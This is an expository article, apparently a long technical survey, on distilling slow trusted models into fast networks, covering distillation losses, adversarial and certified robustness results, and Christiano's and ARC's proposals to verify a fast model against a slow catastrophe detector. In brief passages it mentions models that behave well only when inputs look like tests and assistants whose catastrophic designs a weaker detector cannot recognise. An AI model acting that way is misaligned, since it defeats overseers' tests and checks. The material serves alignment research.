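# Distilling slow verified models into fast networks, and the limits of adversarial training

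## The proposal and the terms it needs

Knowledge distillation trains one machine learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Usually the teacher is large or slow and the student is small and fast, and the aim is to keep most of the teacher's accuracy with much less computation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They followed Rich Caruana and collaborators, who had already compressed a large ensemble (several models whose outputs are combined by averaging or voting) into a single small model.

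Hinton and colleagues wanted to save computation. Averaging the predictions of many large networks improves accuracy, but it takes too much computation to offer to many users. The same trade-off applies when the goal is a model people can trust. A controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step can be proven to respect its constraints and still be too slow to steer a real machine. A vote among many networks may be more reliable than any one of them, and a language model that reasons for pages may be more reliable than one that answers at once, but both multiply the computation each query needs. This leaves a trusted model that is too slow to run and a fast one that people have little reason to trust.

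Using a slow model to label training data for a fast network takes far less compute than deploying the slow model itself. Suppose it takes ten minutes per answer. To serve a million queries a day, an operator would need about 7,000 copies running around the clock, and each user would still wait ten minutes. A hundred copies could label 100,000 training examples in about a week, and they would only have to do it once. Many models that are too slow to deploy can therefore still be used as teachers. Most of the difficulty is in determining whether the student deserves the same trust as the teacher.

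### The distillation loss

A classifier network computes one raw score for each class, its logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $q_i$ that add up to one:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. It is normally 1, and raising it flattens the distribution. Hinton and colleagues illustrate the benefit with handwritten digits. A good network might give one image of a 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. These probabilities carry information about which 2s resemble which other digits, but they are so close to zero that they barely affect the training loss. At a temperature of 20, the logits for the first image give about 0.54 for the 2, 0.27 for the 3 and 0.19 for the 7 (ignoring the other seven digits), which are large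 enough to affect the student's training.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, writes the standard form of the loss for an input $x$ with true label $y$, a student $f$ and a teacher $t$ as

$$\mathcal{L}^{KD}(x,y) = \mathcal{L}(f(x),y) + \lambda\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}_T(f(x),t(x))$$

The term $\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)$ is the ordinary classification loss, typically cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct label. $\mathrm{KL}_T$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's and the teacher's probabilities at temperature $T$. It measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the teacher counts relative to the label. Gradients from the softened targets shrink roughly as $1/T^2$, so multiplying by $T^2$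 keeps the balance between the two terms steady when the temperature changes.

Hinton and colleagues used a cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities in place of the KL divergence. The two differ only by the entropy of the teacher's output, which the student's weights do not affect, so training is the same with either. The researchers got their best results with considerably less weight on the true labels than on the teacher's targets. One can also drop the labels, and then any input the teacher can run on can serve as a training example.

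Distillation can bring a small network's accuracy close to a large one's. On the MNIST handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained the ordinary way made 146. When Hinton and colleagues trained the smaller network to match the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors.

Fidelity is how often or how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's. It has to be measured directly because it can't be inferred from accuracy. The error counts alone, 74 for the student and 67 for the teacher, are not enough to tell whether the two networks fail on the same images. If the student's errors include all of the teacher's, the two may disagree on as few as 7 of the 10,000 test images. If the errors do not overlap, they disagree on 141.

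### Average case and worst case

The distillation loss is an average over training inputs, and nearly every test score is an average over test inputs. A student might agree with its teacher on 99.99% of inputs and give a disastrous answer on the remaining 0.01%. A tester who draws 10,000 random inputs would have a 37% chance of seeing no disastrous answers. In a service that handles a million queries a day, the student would give about a hundred disastrous answers daily.

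Training does little to correct rare, disastrous failures. Suppose one input in 10,000 is disastrous, with a loss of 10, and the loss on an ordinary input is 0.01. The disasters then contribute 0.001 to an average loss of about 0.011. Cutting the loss on ordinary inputs by a tenth, where the answers were already fine, lowers the average by as much as removing every disaster.

Worst-case performance is the loss at the worst input in some stated set. The student in the example is excellent on average and terrible in the worst case, and it takes many random tests to show that such failures are rare. If $n$ random tests turn up no failure, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. This bound is a certificate, which can be either a proof or a statistical bound with a stated confidence. It is useful,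 but it holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs.

Inputs in deployment often differ from those used in testing. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) lists ways a model can pass its tests and still fail catastrophically. Users may happen upon inputs that the testers never considered, or search for a failure with more resources than the testers had, or the model may behave well only when its inputs look like a test. If failures are rare enough, billions of samples may not contain one.

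### Adversarial examples and three accuracies

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. Image classifiers are the standard case, because changes too small for a person to notice can flip their answers. To study this precisely, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) begin *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by fixing the set of changes that the attacker may make. The usual choice lets every input value move by at most ε, the perturbation radius. With ε = 8/255 and pixel values that run from 0 to 255, each value may go up or down by at most eight steps. A picture from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 values with up to 17 options each, or about 10 to the power 3,780 altered versions of one picture, which is too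 many to test one by one.

Researchers report three accuracies for the same network. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly under every attack in a given set. Certified accuracy is the share for which a program called a verifier proves that no allowed change to the image alters the network's correct answer.

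On any given set of images, certified accuracy is at most empirical robust accuracy, which is at most standard accuracy. This is because an image with a proof survives every allowed attack, including the ones tried in the empirical test, and an image that survives those attacks was classified correctly before them. The quantity of interest, the share of images for which no successful attack exists, lies between the certified and empirical figures.

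That gap can be large. De Palma trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 against attacks of radius 8/255. Its standard accuracy was 78.16%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used battery of attacks, was 41.62%. Its certified accuracy was 0.0%. De Palma ran the verifier on only the first 500 test images because of the computation required, with a limit of 600 seconds per image, and it did not finish a proof for any of them. Many of the images that survived AutoAttack may still be safe, since an unfinished proof does not mean that an attack exists.

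### Training against an attacker

The method behind that network is adversarial training, which trains a model on the worst inputs that an attack can find. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a problem with one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed changes and $L$ for the loss. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss most on a given image. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the images. The objective thus combines the two notions of performance, since it is worst-case within the small neighbourhood of each image and average-case across images.

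Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, starts from a point inside the allowed set and computes from the gradient whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. It then moves every value a small step in the harmful direction, pulls any value that has strayed beyond ε back to the limit, and repeats. In symbols, with step size α and $\Pi$ for the pulling back,

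$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

Mądry and colleagues point out that a small value of the objective is a guarantee, because if the loss is small at the worst allowed change, no allowed change can fool the network. This holds for the exact maximum, but PGD returns the loss at the worst point it reached, which is only a lower bound on that maximum. A verifier computes an upper bound. If the attack reaches a loss of 0.4 on some image and the verifier can only show that the loss never exceeds 3, the maximum is somewhere between the two, and a guarantee has to use the 3. Certified training, an alternative to adversarial training, includes such an upper bound in the training loss, alone or combined with attacks, to bring the bound down and make proofs possible.

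### A slow model as the specification

The idea of using verification to pass reliability from a slow model to a fast one comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory. In 2018, Christiano wrote that he wanted models that never fail catastrophically, even on rare or unfamiliar inputs. He worried less about a system that blunders when it meets something new than about one that stays competent but pursues a goal nobody intended. Adversarial training helps only with failures the adversary finds, and finding rarer ones may become exponentially harder, whereas a proof would also cover inputs nobody has tried.

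Verifying a model requires a specification, an exact statement of what the model must or must not do. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) contrasts neural networks with the factorial program that Alan Turing proved correct in 1949. Turing could show that the program matched the mathematical definition of the factorial. There is no such definition of recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi, and people use machine learning for these tasks because they cannot write one down.

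People can write formulas for narrow requirements. For example, small changes to a photograph should not change its label, a factory robot should not exceed a certain speed, and a collision-avoidance network should turn an aircraft right when another approaches from the left. Nobody knows how to write a formula for "never do anything catastrophic".

Christiano's way round this was to borrow the judgement of an overseer, meaning whoever evaluates the system's behaviour. A strong overseer could plausibly recognise a catastrophic answer when shown one, even without a definition that covers all of them. An overseer is a physical process, though, and a verifier works on mathematical objects. So the next step is to train a model of the overseer. Call it $C$, and let it take an input together with the fast model's output and return 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The specification for the fast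 model $f$ is then

$$C(x, f(x)) = 0 \quad\text{for every input } x.$$

So far this only moves the problem from trusting $f$ to trusting $C$, as Christiano granted straight away. But $C$ is needed only before deployment, so it can be far slower than a model that has to answer users, and the extra time for longer reasoning and more cross-checks can make it more reliable. If a verifier then proves the statement above, the fast model has the property that the slow one defined, and verification would have distilled a very slow reliable model into a fast reliable one.

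The word "distil" has a broader meaning here than in Hinton and colleagues. Their method trains the student to approximate targets from the slow model on the inputs in the training set. In Christiano's proposal, the slow model defines acceptable behaviour, and a verifier checks the student against that standard on all inputs. One slow model could serve both purposes, but only the check on all inputs gives a guarantee.

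The Alignment Research Center later made the proposal more concrete. Its version has a powerful engineering assistant and a catastrophe detector that developers have the resources to run during training but not on everything the assistant produces afterwards. The default plan is to use a weaker model that the developers already trust as the detector, and to compensate for its weakness. The detector gets more time than the assistant had, can question the assistant about each part of a design and look for inconsistencies, can run its own experiments, and flags whatever it cannot understand.

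ARC admits that it does not know how to build a good enough detector. If the assistant is much more capable than the detector, there may be catastrophic designs that the detector cannot recognise, so even a flawless proof that the assistant never triggers it would not rule out disaster. Some harmless designs may also trigger the detector by accident, much as adversarial examples fool an image classifier, and if these are common enough, they make it hard to identify a model that is actually dangerous. Any certificate against a learned specification is conditional in this way, because the slow model's mistakes carry over along with its judgement.

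### Extending the chain, and its first link

Christiano hoped to get a trusted slow model by amplification. Amplification takes a process $H$ that answers questions, such as a person, and builds a more capable process from it, by giving it more time or dividing a hard question among many copies. If the overseer is an amplified $H$, then a trusted model of $H$ is enough to get a trusted model of the overseer, since the model can replace $H$ wherever the procedure uses it.

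Amplifying a trusted fast model $H_0$ produces a slow overseer, which serves as the specification for a new fast model $H_1$. Once $H_1$ is verified against that specification, it is amplified into a stronger overseer, and the process repeats. Returning to a fast model each round keeps the computation manageable. If one round of amplification makes a thousand calls to the model underneath, three rounds with no new fast models in between need a billion calls per answer. With a fast verified model at each stage, an answer from the current overseer needs a thousand.

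Each stage also depends on all the earlier ones, because the specification for $H_2$ includes $H_1$. This does no harm if every proof is valid. With statistical certificates, the risk of error accumulates across stages. If the errors are independent, ten stages at 99% confidence each give about 90% confidence in the whole chain. Voting among copies can recover some reliability. Experiments with language models have tested versions of the amplify-and-distil loop without the proofs.

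The chain still needs a trusted first model, $H_0$, and there is no earlier trusted model to build it from. Christiano suggested that one might restrict the first stage to a small range of questions, use models weak enough for worst-case guarantees to be practical, or leave the human out and begin from some simple, explicit core of reasoning. Christiano considered each option plausible but worked out none of them. The problem was unsolved in 2018, and nothing in ARC's later writing solves it.

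### What it costs to check every input

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that the verification would be practical. Shah objected that most methods assume fast and unlimited access to the specification, but this specification takes a lot of computation to query. Someone would have to extend it to all possible inputs from a limited number of queries. Christiano replied that if the specification takes somewhat more computation than the model, verification should take only somewhat more computation as well.

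Shah then recast the objection as a matter of counting. A worst-case guarantee takes orders of magnitude more queries to the model and the specification than training does, and the ratio gets worse as the environment gets more complex. (Shah allowed that the point weakens if the training data cover everything the environment can do, mainly because training is then ruinously expensive too.)

Even if an input consists of only thirty yes-or-no facts, checking the slow model on every possible input means about 1.07 billion queries. At ten minutes per answer, that would take one copy of the model some 20,000 years, while the 100,000 training queries would take it about two. Each additional fact doubles the time needed for the full check but need not change the time needed for training.

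Christiano answered that the ratio depends on the property. Some properties are easy to satisfy, either because a random model has them or because for any given model there is a similar one that does. If the property is easy and the behaviour being trained is hard enough to take up nearly all of the model's capacity, verification may add little to the total resources needed. For example, Albarghouthi's speed limit for a factory robot can be enforced by adding a last step to the network that caps the commanded speed. The property then holds on every input, whatever the rest of the network computes, and no queries are needed. Shah agreed that the ratio is not always bad and that the objection was therefore not a clear obstruction.

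That concession is fair but limited. Robustness to small perturbations does not look easy in Christiano's sense. De Palma reports that networks whose robustness a verifier can prove still have significantly lower standard accuracy. The property Christiano cared about most, that a careful overseer would never call an output catastrophic, has no obvious capping step, and the only simple way to guarantee it is to use a model that declines every request.

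Shah's count also assumes that the verifier checks by making queries, which isn't necessary. A verifier that can read the weights of $f$ and $C$ may reason about whole regions of inputs at once. Christiano described how a proof can be shorter than an input-by-input check. A complete answer to an adversary would list every input and show that each one is fine, but that list is exponentially long. A proof system shortens it by letting the adversary also use "attacks" that no real input could carry out. If this stronger adversary fails, the real one fails too, and the argument for that can be short.

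This helps only if $C$ is a program whose internals can be read, which a panel of human experts is not. Even then, size is a problem. The Alignment Research Center notes that a fast network followed by a detector network is just a larger network, and according to De Palma, the worst-case running time of complete verification is exponential in network size. The size that makes a slow specification trustworthy therefore also makes the proof harder to find. This is probably the most serious difficulty in the 2018 proposal, after the missing first link.

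The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved away from proofs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from 2026, describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe by analysing its internal workings, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. ARC already has estimators that beat random sampling for simple networks, on average over their possible weights, but not for large trained models. The new plan keeps the slow specification almost unchanged. It still needs a mathematically well-defined function, possibly slow and impractical, that scores the model's outputs. The account describes this function as the most neglected part of the agenda. In *returning to arc*, written when he became ARC's executive director again, Christiano (2026) gives about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before AI makes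 its researchers' work obsolete.

### Three meanings of "inherit"

When people say that a student inherits its teacher's good behaviour, they may mean that its answers are similar to the teacher's on inputs of the same kind as the training set. The distillation loss directly optimises this fidelity, and an ordinary held-out test measures it. The student that matched its teacher on 99.99% of inputs was still dangerous, even though it had inherited its teacher's behaviour in this sense.

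They may also mean similar resistance to attack, so that the student's empirical robust accuracy comes close to the teacher's under the same set of attacks. Testing this requires attacking the student itself, because PGD follows the gradients of the network it attacks, and the student has different gradients from the teacher.

The most demanding sense is that the student has the same certificate as the teacher, meaning that a specification proved for the teacher also provably holds for the student. The teacher's proof does not carry over by itself, because it concerns the teacher's weights or algorithm, which the student does not share. Someone must either prove the specification again for the student or prove that the student's outputs stay close enough to the teacher's that the specification still follows from the original proof.

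A network can resist attacks without a certificate, like the one that kept 41.62% of its answers under AutoAttack, none of which had a proof. Nor does a certificate guarantee similar answers. A network that outputs "cat" for every picture is provably robust at every radius, and because one in ten CIFAR-10 test pictures shows a cat, its standard, empirical robust and certified accuracies there are all exactly 10%.

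## What a student inherits when it only imitates the teacher

### How often students match their teachers

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that image classifiers trained by distillation usually fail to match their teacher's answers consistently, even when they have enough capacity to do so and the distillation loss directly rewards fidelity.

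The students learned from the teacher's outputs alone, with no true labels, and two metrics measured their fidelity to the teacher. Top-1 agreement is the share of test images for which student and teacher rank the same class first. The average KL divergence between their probabilities also reflects differences among the less likely classes.

Two accurate models often agree even if neither learned from the other, so agreement between a student and its teacher is easy to misread. Models with 75% and 95% accuracy must agree on at least 70% of images, while models with 55% and 95% accuracy can agree on at most 60%. The researchers therefore trained control students on a separate, independently trained teacher and measured how often those students agreed with the original teacher. Only agreement above the control's level is evidence that a student learned something specific to its own teacher.

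In an easy case, distillation produced a close copy of the teacher, as people expect it to. The teacher was LeNet-5, a small early network, trained on just 200 handwritten digits to about 85% accuracy. A student with the same architecture, trained on the teacher's outputs for up to about 758,000 images of handwritten characters, agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images.

The result did not carry over to a harder task. Stanton and colleagues distilled a ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, into a network of the same architecture on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. Even with 50,000 synthetic images added to the training set, agreement on test images stayed below 80%. The student had enough capacity to match the teacher perfectly, since a copy of the teacher's weights would have done so. When the teacher was an ensemble of five such networks, the best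 of many training recipes reached 86% agreement. The control students often did nearly as well. The researchers saw the same low fidelity with another architecture, on the much larger ImageNet collection of photographs, and on film reviews.

A student with low fidelity to its teacher can still be accurate. When a ResNet-56 learned from another ResNet-56 on a small training set, the student was more accurate than the teacher, and adding data raised its fidelity but lowered its accuracy. A student can only beat its teacher by disagreeing with it. That disagreement is welcome if the goal is accuracy, but it is a problem for anyone relying on a careful check of the teacher, because the check does not cover the answers where the two differ.

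*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that students that gain more from distillation also match their teachers more closely, but never perfectly. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher.

### Why the match is poor

Stanton and colleagues trained the student on rotations, colour changes, blends of two photographs and synthetic images, but this did little to bring it closer to the teacher. More varied images might have helped because many different networks could match the teacher on the original training images and differ elsewhere. Ordinary crops and flips at a temperature of 4 gave 84.5% agreement with the five-network ensemble, and the best recipe gave 86%. Adding random noise or unrelated images made the match worse.

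They also checked whether it matters that student and teacher usually train on the same images. They trained the teacher on one half of the training set and distilled it on the other half. Fidelity was somewhat higher than when the student reused the teacher's half, but accuracy was lower, and the best agreement in any version of the experiment was around 85%.

The stronger explanation is that optimisation fails to find a student that matches the teacher, even on the training images. With the 50,000 synthetic images, the ResNet-56 student matched a teacher with the same architecture on only 95% of its own training set. With rotations, vertical flips and colour changes combined, the figure was 60%. Yet that combination gave better agreement on test images than some recipes that fit the training data much better. More varied images narrow down which function the student has to learn, but they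 also make that function harder to learn.

The most informative experiment used a smaller network, ResNet-20, again with a student of the same architecture. The student matched the teacher on 78.95% of training images after 300 passes over the training data, and on 83.3% after 5,000. The researchers then started the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's finished weights. When a quarter of the blend came from the teacher, the match after training was still poor. At three-eighths, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. A student with the teacher's finished weights would match it perfectly, but gradient descent could not reach that solution from a random start, even when the student started from the same random weights as the teacher.

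This is good evidence when teacher and student are identical. It is weaker for an ensemble teacher, because nobody knows whether a single network of the student's size can match it perfectly. In the supplement to *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, going from a 56-layer to a 110-layer student improved accuracy but not fidelity, so capacity does not seem to be the main obstacle there either. The fix that worked is not available in practice, because a student that is smaller than its teacher, or built differently, cannot start from the teacher's weights.

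### Robustness from unaltered images

Test agreement covers only ordinary images, so a student could match its teacher on all of them and still be easy to attack. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) examined whether students inherit robustness anyway. They distilled adversarially trained teachers on unaltered images into MobileNetV2, a small network designed for mobile devices, and attacked the students with PGD at ε = 8/255.

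The results varied widely between teachers. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 teacher with an empirical robust accuracy of 44.46% produced a student with 38.21%. A larger teacher, a WideResNet with 45.75%, produced a student with 5.46%. Another WideResNet, trained with a variant of adversarial training called TRADES, had 56.61%, and its student had 21.69%. On CIFAR-100, the teacher had 28.36% and the student had 1.30%.

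Even the successful student, which had learned from the teacher's outputs alone, was fragile. When Goldblum and colleagues shifted 1% of the weight in the loss to the true labels, its robust accuracy dropped from 38.21% to 28.36%. At 5%, a small weight of the usual size, robust accuracy was only 9.65%, while standard accuracy had risen from 76.86% to 91.58%.

Some of the 38.21% may also have been an artefact of the attack. In *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) repeated the experiment with other networks, training both teacher and student at Goldblum and colleagues' temperature of 30. The students looked moderately robust when they were attacked at the usual temperature of 1, but their robustness dropped sharply when the attack also used 30.

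They attribute the attack's failure to vanishing gradients. A network trained at a high temperature can learn very large logits, so at temperature 1 its probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1. The gradient that PGD follows then nearly disappears, and PGD fails to find adversarial examples that exist. In their tests, teachers with robust accuracies of 47.67% and 51.15% produced students with 20.89% and 2.83%, though the attack on the students was somewhat stronger.

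### Putting the attack inside the distillation

Goldblum and colleagues' remedy, Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), changes the input on which the student has to match the teacher:

$$\mathcal{L}^{ARD}(x,y) = \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}_T\big(f(x+\delta),\,t(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)$$

Here δ is the worst change that PGD finds for the current student, and α sets the weight on the teacher. Each training step gives the student the altered image and moves its output towards the teacher's output for the unaltered one. In most experiments the researchers set α = 1, which makes this adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the true label.

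The teacher never has to process an altered image, so developers can compute its outputs once and store them, which helps when the teacher is slow. Attacking the student during training still takes a long time. On one graphics card, ARD took 41 hours, about as long as adversarial training, while distillation on unaltered images took 5.

ARD worked where plain distillation had failed. On CIFAR-100, the small student reached 27.64% robust accuracy, close to the teacher's 28.36% and well above the 22.80% that the same network reached through adversarial training without a teacher. The student had about 5% of the teacher's parameters and did about 1.4% as much arithmetic per image. On CIFAR-10, a student of the ResNet-18 teacher reached 50.22% robust accuracy, higher than the teacher's 44.46%.

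Most of the student's robustness, however, came from the attacks during its own training. Goldblum and colleagues also ran ARD with an ordinary ResNet-18 teacher, trained without attacks. PGD fools this type of network on every image, yet the student trained from it still reached 44.61%, about six points below the student of a robust teacher.

### The 2026 comparison

The cleanest test of what imitation passes on comes from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, who ran it while developing AD-CERT, a method for training provable students. Teacher and student had the same seven-layer architecture, so the student had all the capacity it needed. The researchers adversarially trained one teacher for each of two radii on CIFAR-10 and then compared four ways of distilling it:

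- Match the teacher's outputs on clean (unaltered) images, as in ordinary distillation.
- Match the teacher's clean outputs while the student processes attacked images, as in ARD with no weight on the labels.
- Do both at once, with one-sixth of the weight on clean images and five-sixths on attacked ones. This is an existing method called RSLAD.
- Match the teacher's internal features, the activations that feed its final layer, while the student processes attacked images. This version also trains on the true labels.

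Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network | Standard accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Standard accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | 78.95% | 42.48% |
| Student, clean outputs | 89.89% | 30.72% | 81.32% | 0.52% |
| Student, attacked outputs | 88.64% | 73.62% | 77.08% | 41.64% |
| Student, both | 87.88% | 73.32% | 76.47% | 42.38% |
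| Student, attacked features | 89.52% | 73.55% | 78.95% | 37.49% |

The student that copied clean outputs had higher standard accuracy than its teacher at both radii. But under AutoAttack at radius 8/255, it classified only about 0.5% of images correctly, compared with more than 40% for the teacher. Testing only on ordinary images would not have revealed this failure.

Matching outputs on attacked images kept the student's robust accuracy within about 1.2 points of the teacher's at both radii and lowered standard accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Matching features worked equally well at the small radius but lost five points at the large one. Melis and colleagues give a single result for each method, so differences of a point or so may be chance, but the 42-point loss from copying the teacher on clean images is far too large to be chance. Training at temperature 1 also avoids the high-temperature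 artefact that may have inflated the 2019 figures.

### What the clean loss leaves open

Ordinary distillation compares student and teacher only at the training images. On CIFAR-10, the loss constrains the student's ten class scores for each image, but it does not directly constrain the 30,720 numbers that describe how those scores respond to each of the 3,072 pixel values.

Suppose that on some image, both networks have a margin of 2, meaning the correct class's logit is 2 higher than the runner-up's. If the margin changes linearly around the image, the worst allowed change lowers it by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes over all pixel values. Take ε = 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If the teacher's margin has an average absolute slope of 0.01, the worst change lowers it by about 0.96, and the teacher still classifies the image correctly. If the student's margin has an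 average absolute slope of 0.03, the worst change lowers it by about 2.9, and the student misclassifies the image. The two networks agree perfectly on the unaltered image, so no measurement of fidelity there would reveal the difference.

Attacked images help because PGD searches for directions in which the current student's output changes sharply, and the loss then pulls the output at that point back towards the teacher's. The attacks have to target the student. When Goldblum and colleagues added adversarial examples computed against the teacher to ordinary distillation, the student's robust accuracy rose only from 38.21% to 38.33%. This may be because the student has its own weak directions, which attacks on another network mostly miss.

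Melis and colleagues prove how close the match has to be. Suppose the teacher classifies an unaltered image correctly. If every logit of the student on the altered image differs from the teacher's logit on the unaltered one by less than half the teacher's margin, the student classifies the altered image correctly too. With a margin of 2, every logit must be within 1. The guarantee holds for each altered image that meets this condition, but training with PGD enforces the condition, at best, on the few altered versions that the attack reaches.

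### Matching the slopes

Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, constrain the slopes directly. Their method, knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment (KDIGA), adds a term to the ordinary distillation loss:

$$\lambda_{IGA}\,\big\lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x),y) - \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(t(x),y) \big\rVert_2$$

Each gradient measures how fast a network's classification loss changes with each pixel value, and the term is zero when the two gradients are identical. KDIGA uses no attacks during training, so it requires much less compute than ARD.

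Shao and colleagues also offer a theorem that if no change within some radius alters the teacher's answer on any training image, then no such change alters the student's answer either. The theorem assumes that the student's training loss is exactly zero on every training image and that both networks are linear within that radius of each image.

The proof starts from zero loss, which means that the student's outputs and loss gradients equal the teacher's at each image. Shao and colleagues infer from the equal loss gradients that each class logit has the same gradient in both networks. A linear function is determined by its value and gradient at one point, so the two networks agree everywhere within the radius. Since the teacher's answer does not change there, neither does the student's.

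The inference about the logits does not hold in general. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the logit gradients $g_i$,

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \big(p_i - \mathbb{1}[i=y]\big)\, g_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$ and the bracket equals 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. With two classes, equal sums do imply that the margins have equal slopes, which is all the theorem needs. With three or more, different logit gradients can give the same sum.

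For example, both networks might give probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, with the first class correct, so the weights are −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. In some direction, the student's second logit might rise steeply and its third fall equally steeply, while all the teacher's logits stay constant. The student's two slopes cancel in the sum, so the loss gradients match exactly. The teacher is robust in that direction, but a short step along it changes the student's prediction to the second class.

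The proof still fails if we take "zero loss" literally. The loss includes the cross-entropy with the true label, which is zero only if the correct class has probability exactly 1. All the weights in the sum would then be zero, so the gradient term would constrain nothing. Matching the gradient of every logit separately would fix the argument, but on CIFAR-10 it would require computing ten gradients per image for each network instead of one.

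The stated assumptions are also far from what happens in training. Stanton and colleagues could not get a student to match its teacher's top answers on the training set, let alone reach zero loss. Shao and colleagues measured how far the loss deviates from a linear prediction within a radius of 8/255. For a KDIGA student on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the deviation was 4.9, compared with a loss of 0.235 on the unaltered images.

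They also prove a bound that assumes neither linearity nor a perfect student. On an altered image, the two networks' losses differ by at most the sum of their deviations from linearity, their losses on the unaltered image, and the radius times the gradient mismatch. But a loss has to be below about 0.69 to guarantee a correct answer, and the student's deviation from linearity alone is seven times that. Neither this bound nor the earlier result certifies a real student.

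As a training method, KDIGA does improve on clean copying, mostly at small radii. On ImageNet, Shao and colleagues distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 and attacked both with PGD, again with pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Perturbation radius | Teacher | Student, ordinary distillation | Student, KDIGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 61.9% | 25.7% | 48.2% |
| 0.003 | 59.4% | 1.5% | 37.5% |
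| 0.005 | 57.2% | 0.0% | 26.5% |
| 0.01 | 49.0% | 0.0% | 9.2% |

The KDIGA student kept 78% of the teacher's robust accuracy at the smallest radius and 19% at the largest radius, which is still only about 2.5/255. One would expect this decline, because a gradient describes a function less accurately further from the point where it is computed.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a TRADES-trained WideResNet with 56.68% robust accuracy produced a KDIGA student with 17.81%, compared with 5.97% for ordinary distillation. A later version of the paper, *How and When Adversarial Robustness Improves in Knowledge Distillation?*, reports 25.35% for KDIGA. Shao and colleagues report a similar 20.73% for ARD, but they gave the true labels half the weight and note that ARD is more robust without them. Goldblum and colleagues had reached 50.42% with ARD, using the same types of teacher and student. KDIGA's advantage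 is standard accuracy, 93.03% against 82.63% for Goldblum's ARD student.

The later version also reports 50.77% robust accuracy for a small network that repeatedly distilled itself with KDIGA, without a robust teacher or adversarial training. That would be remarkable, but the accuracy was measured only against PGD. KDIGA shapes the gradients that PGD follows, so the result needs confirmation from attacks that do not depend on gradients.

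### Matching internal features on clean images

Vaishnavi and colleagues' Robust Representation Matching (RRM) is a variant that takes less compute. It trains the student on clean images, mainly to match the teacher's activations in the layer before the output, with a small weight on the true labels. In their CIFAR-10 experiments this layer has 512 values, so matching it constrains the student far more per image than matching ten class scores would.

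A ResNet-50 student with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 teacher reached 48.67% robust accuracy at 8/255 after 32 minutes of training. Adversarial training of the same ResNet-50, with the same engineering speed-ups, reached 50.47% in 193 minutes. RRM and KDIGA both show that training on clean images can pass on some robustness if the student must match more than the teacher's outputs.

RRM gets its best results by distilling a small teacher into a larger student, which saves training time but doesn't help replace a slow model with a fast one. It does much worse in the other direction. Under a different limit on the size of changes, a VGG11, which is a simpler network, reached 23.74% as the student of a ResNet-50. The same VGG11 reached 46.08% when Vaishnavi and colleagues trained it adversarially without a teacher.

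## What adversarial training finds and what it misses

Nearly all the robust students described so far get their robustness from adversarial training, either their own or their teacher's, so they share its limits. Adversarial training uses an attack to search for harmful changes to the input, and the changes that the attack misses have no direct effect on training.

### A lower bound on the worst case

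Let $\hat\delta$ be the change that the attack returns for an image $x$ with label $y$. It is one of the allowed changes, so

$$L(\theta, x+\hat\delta, y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

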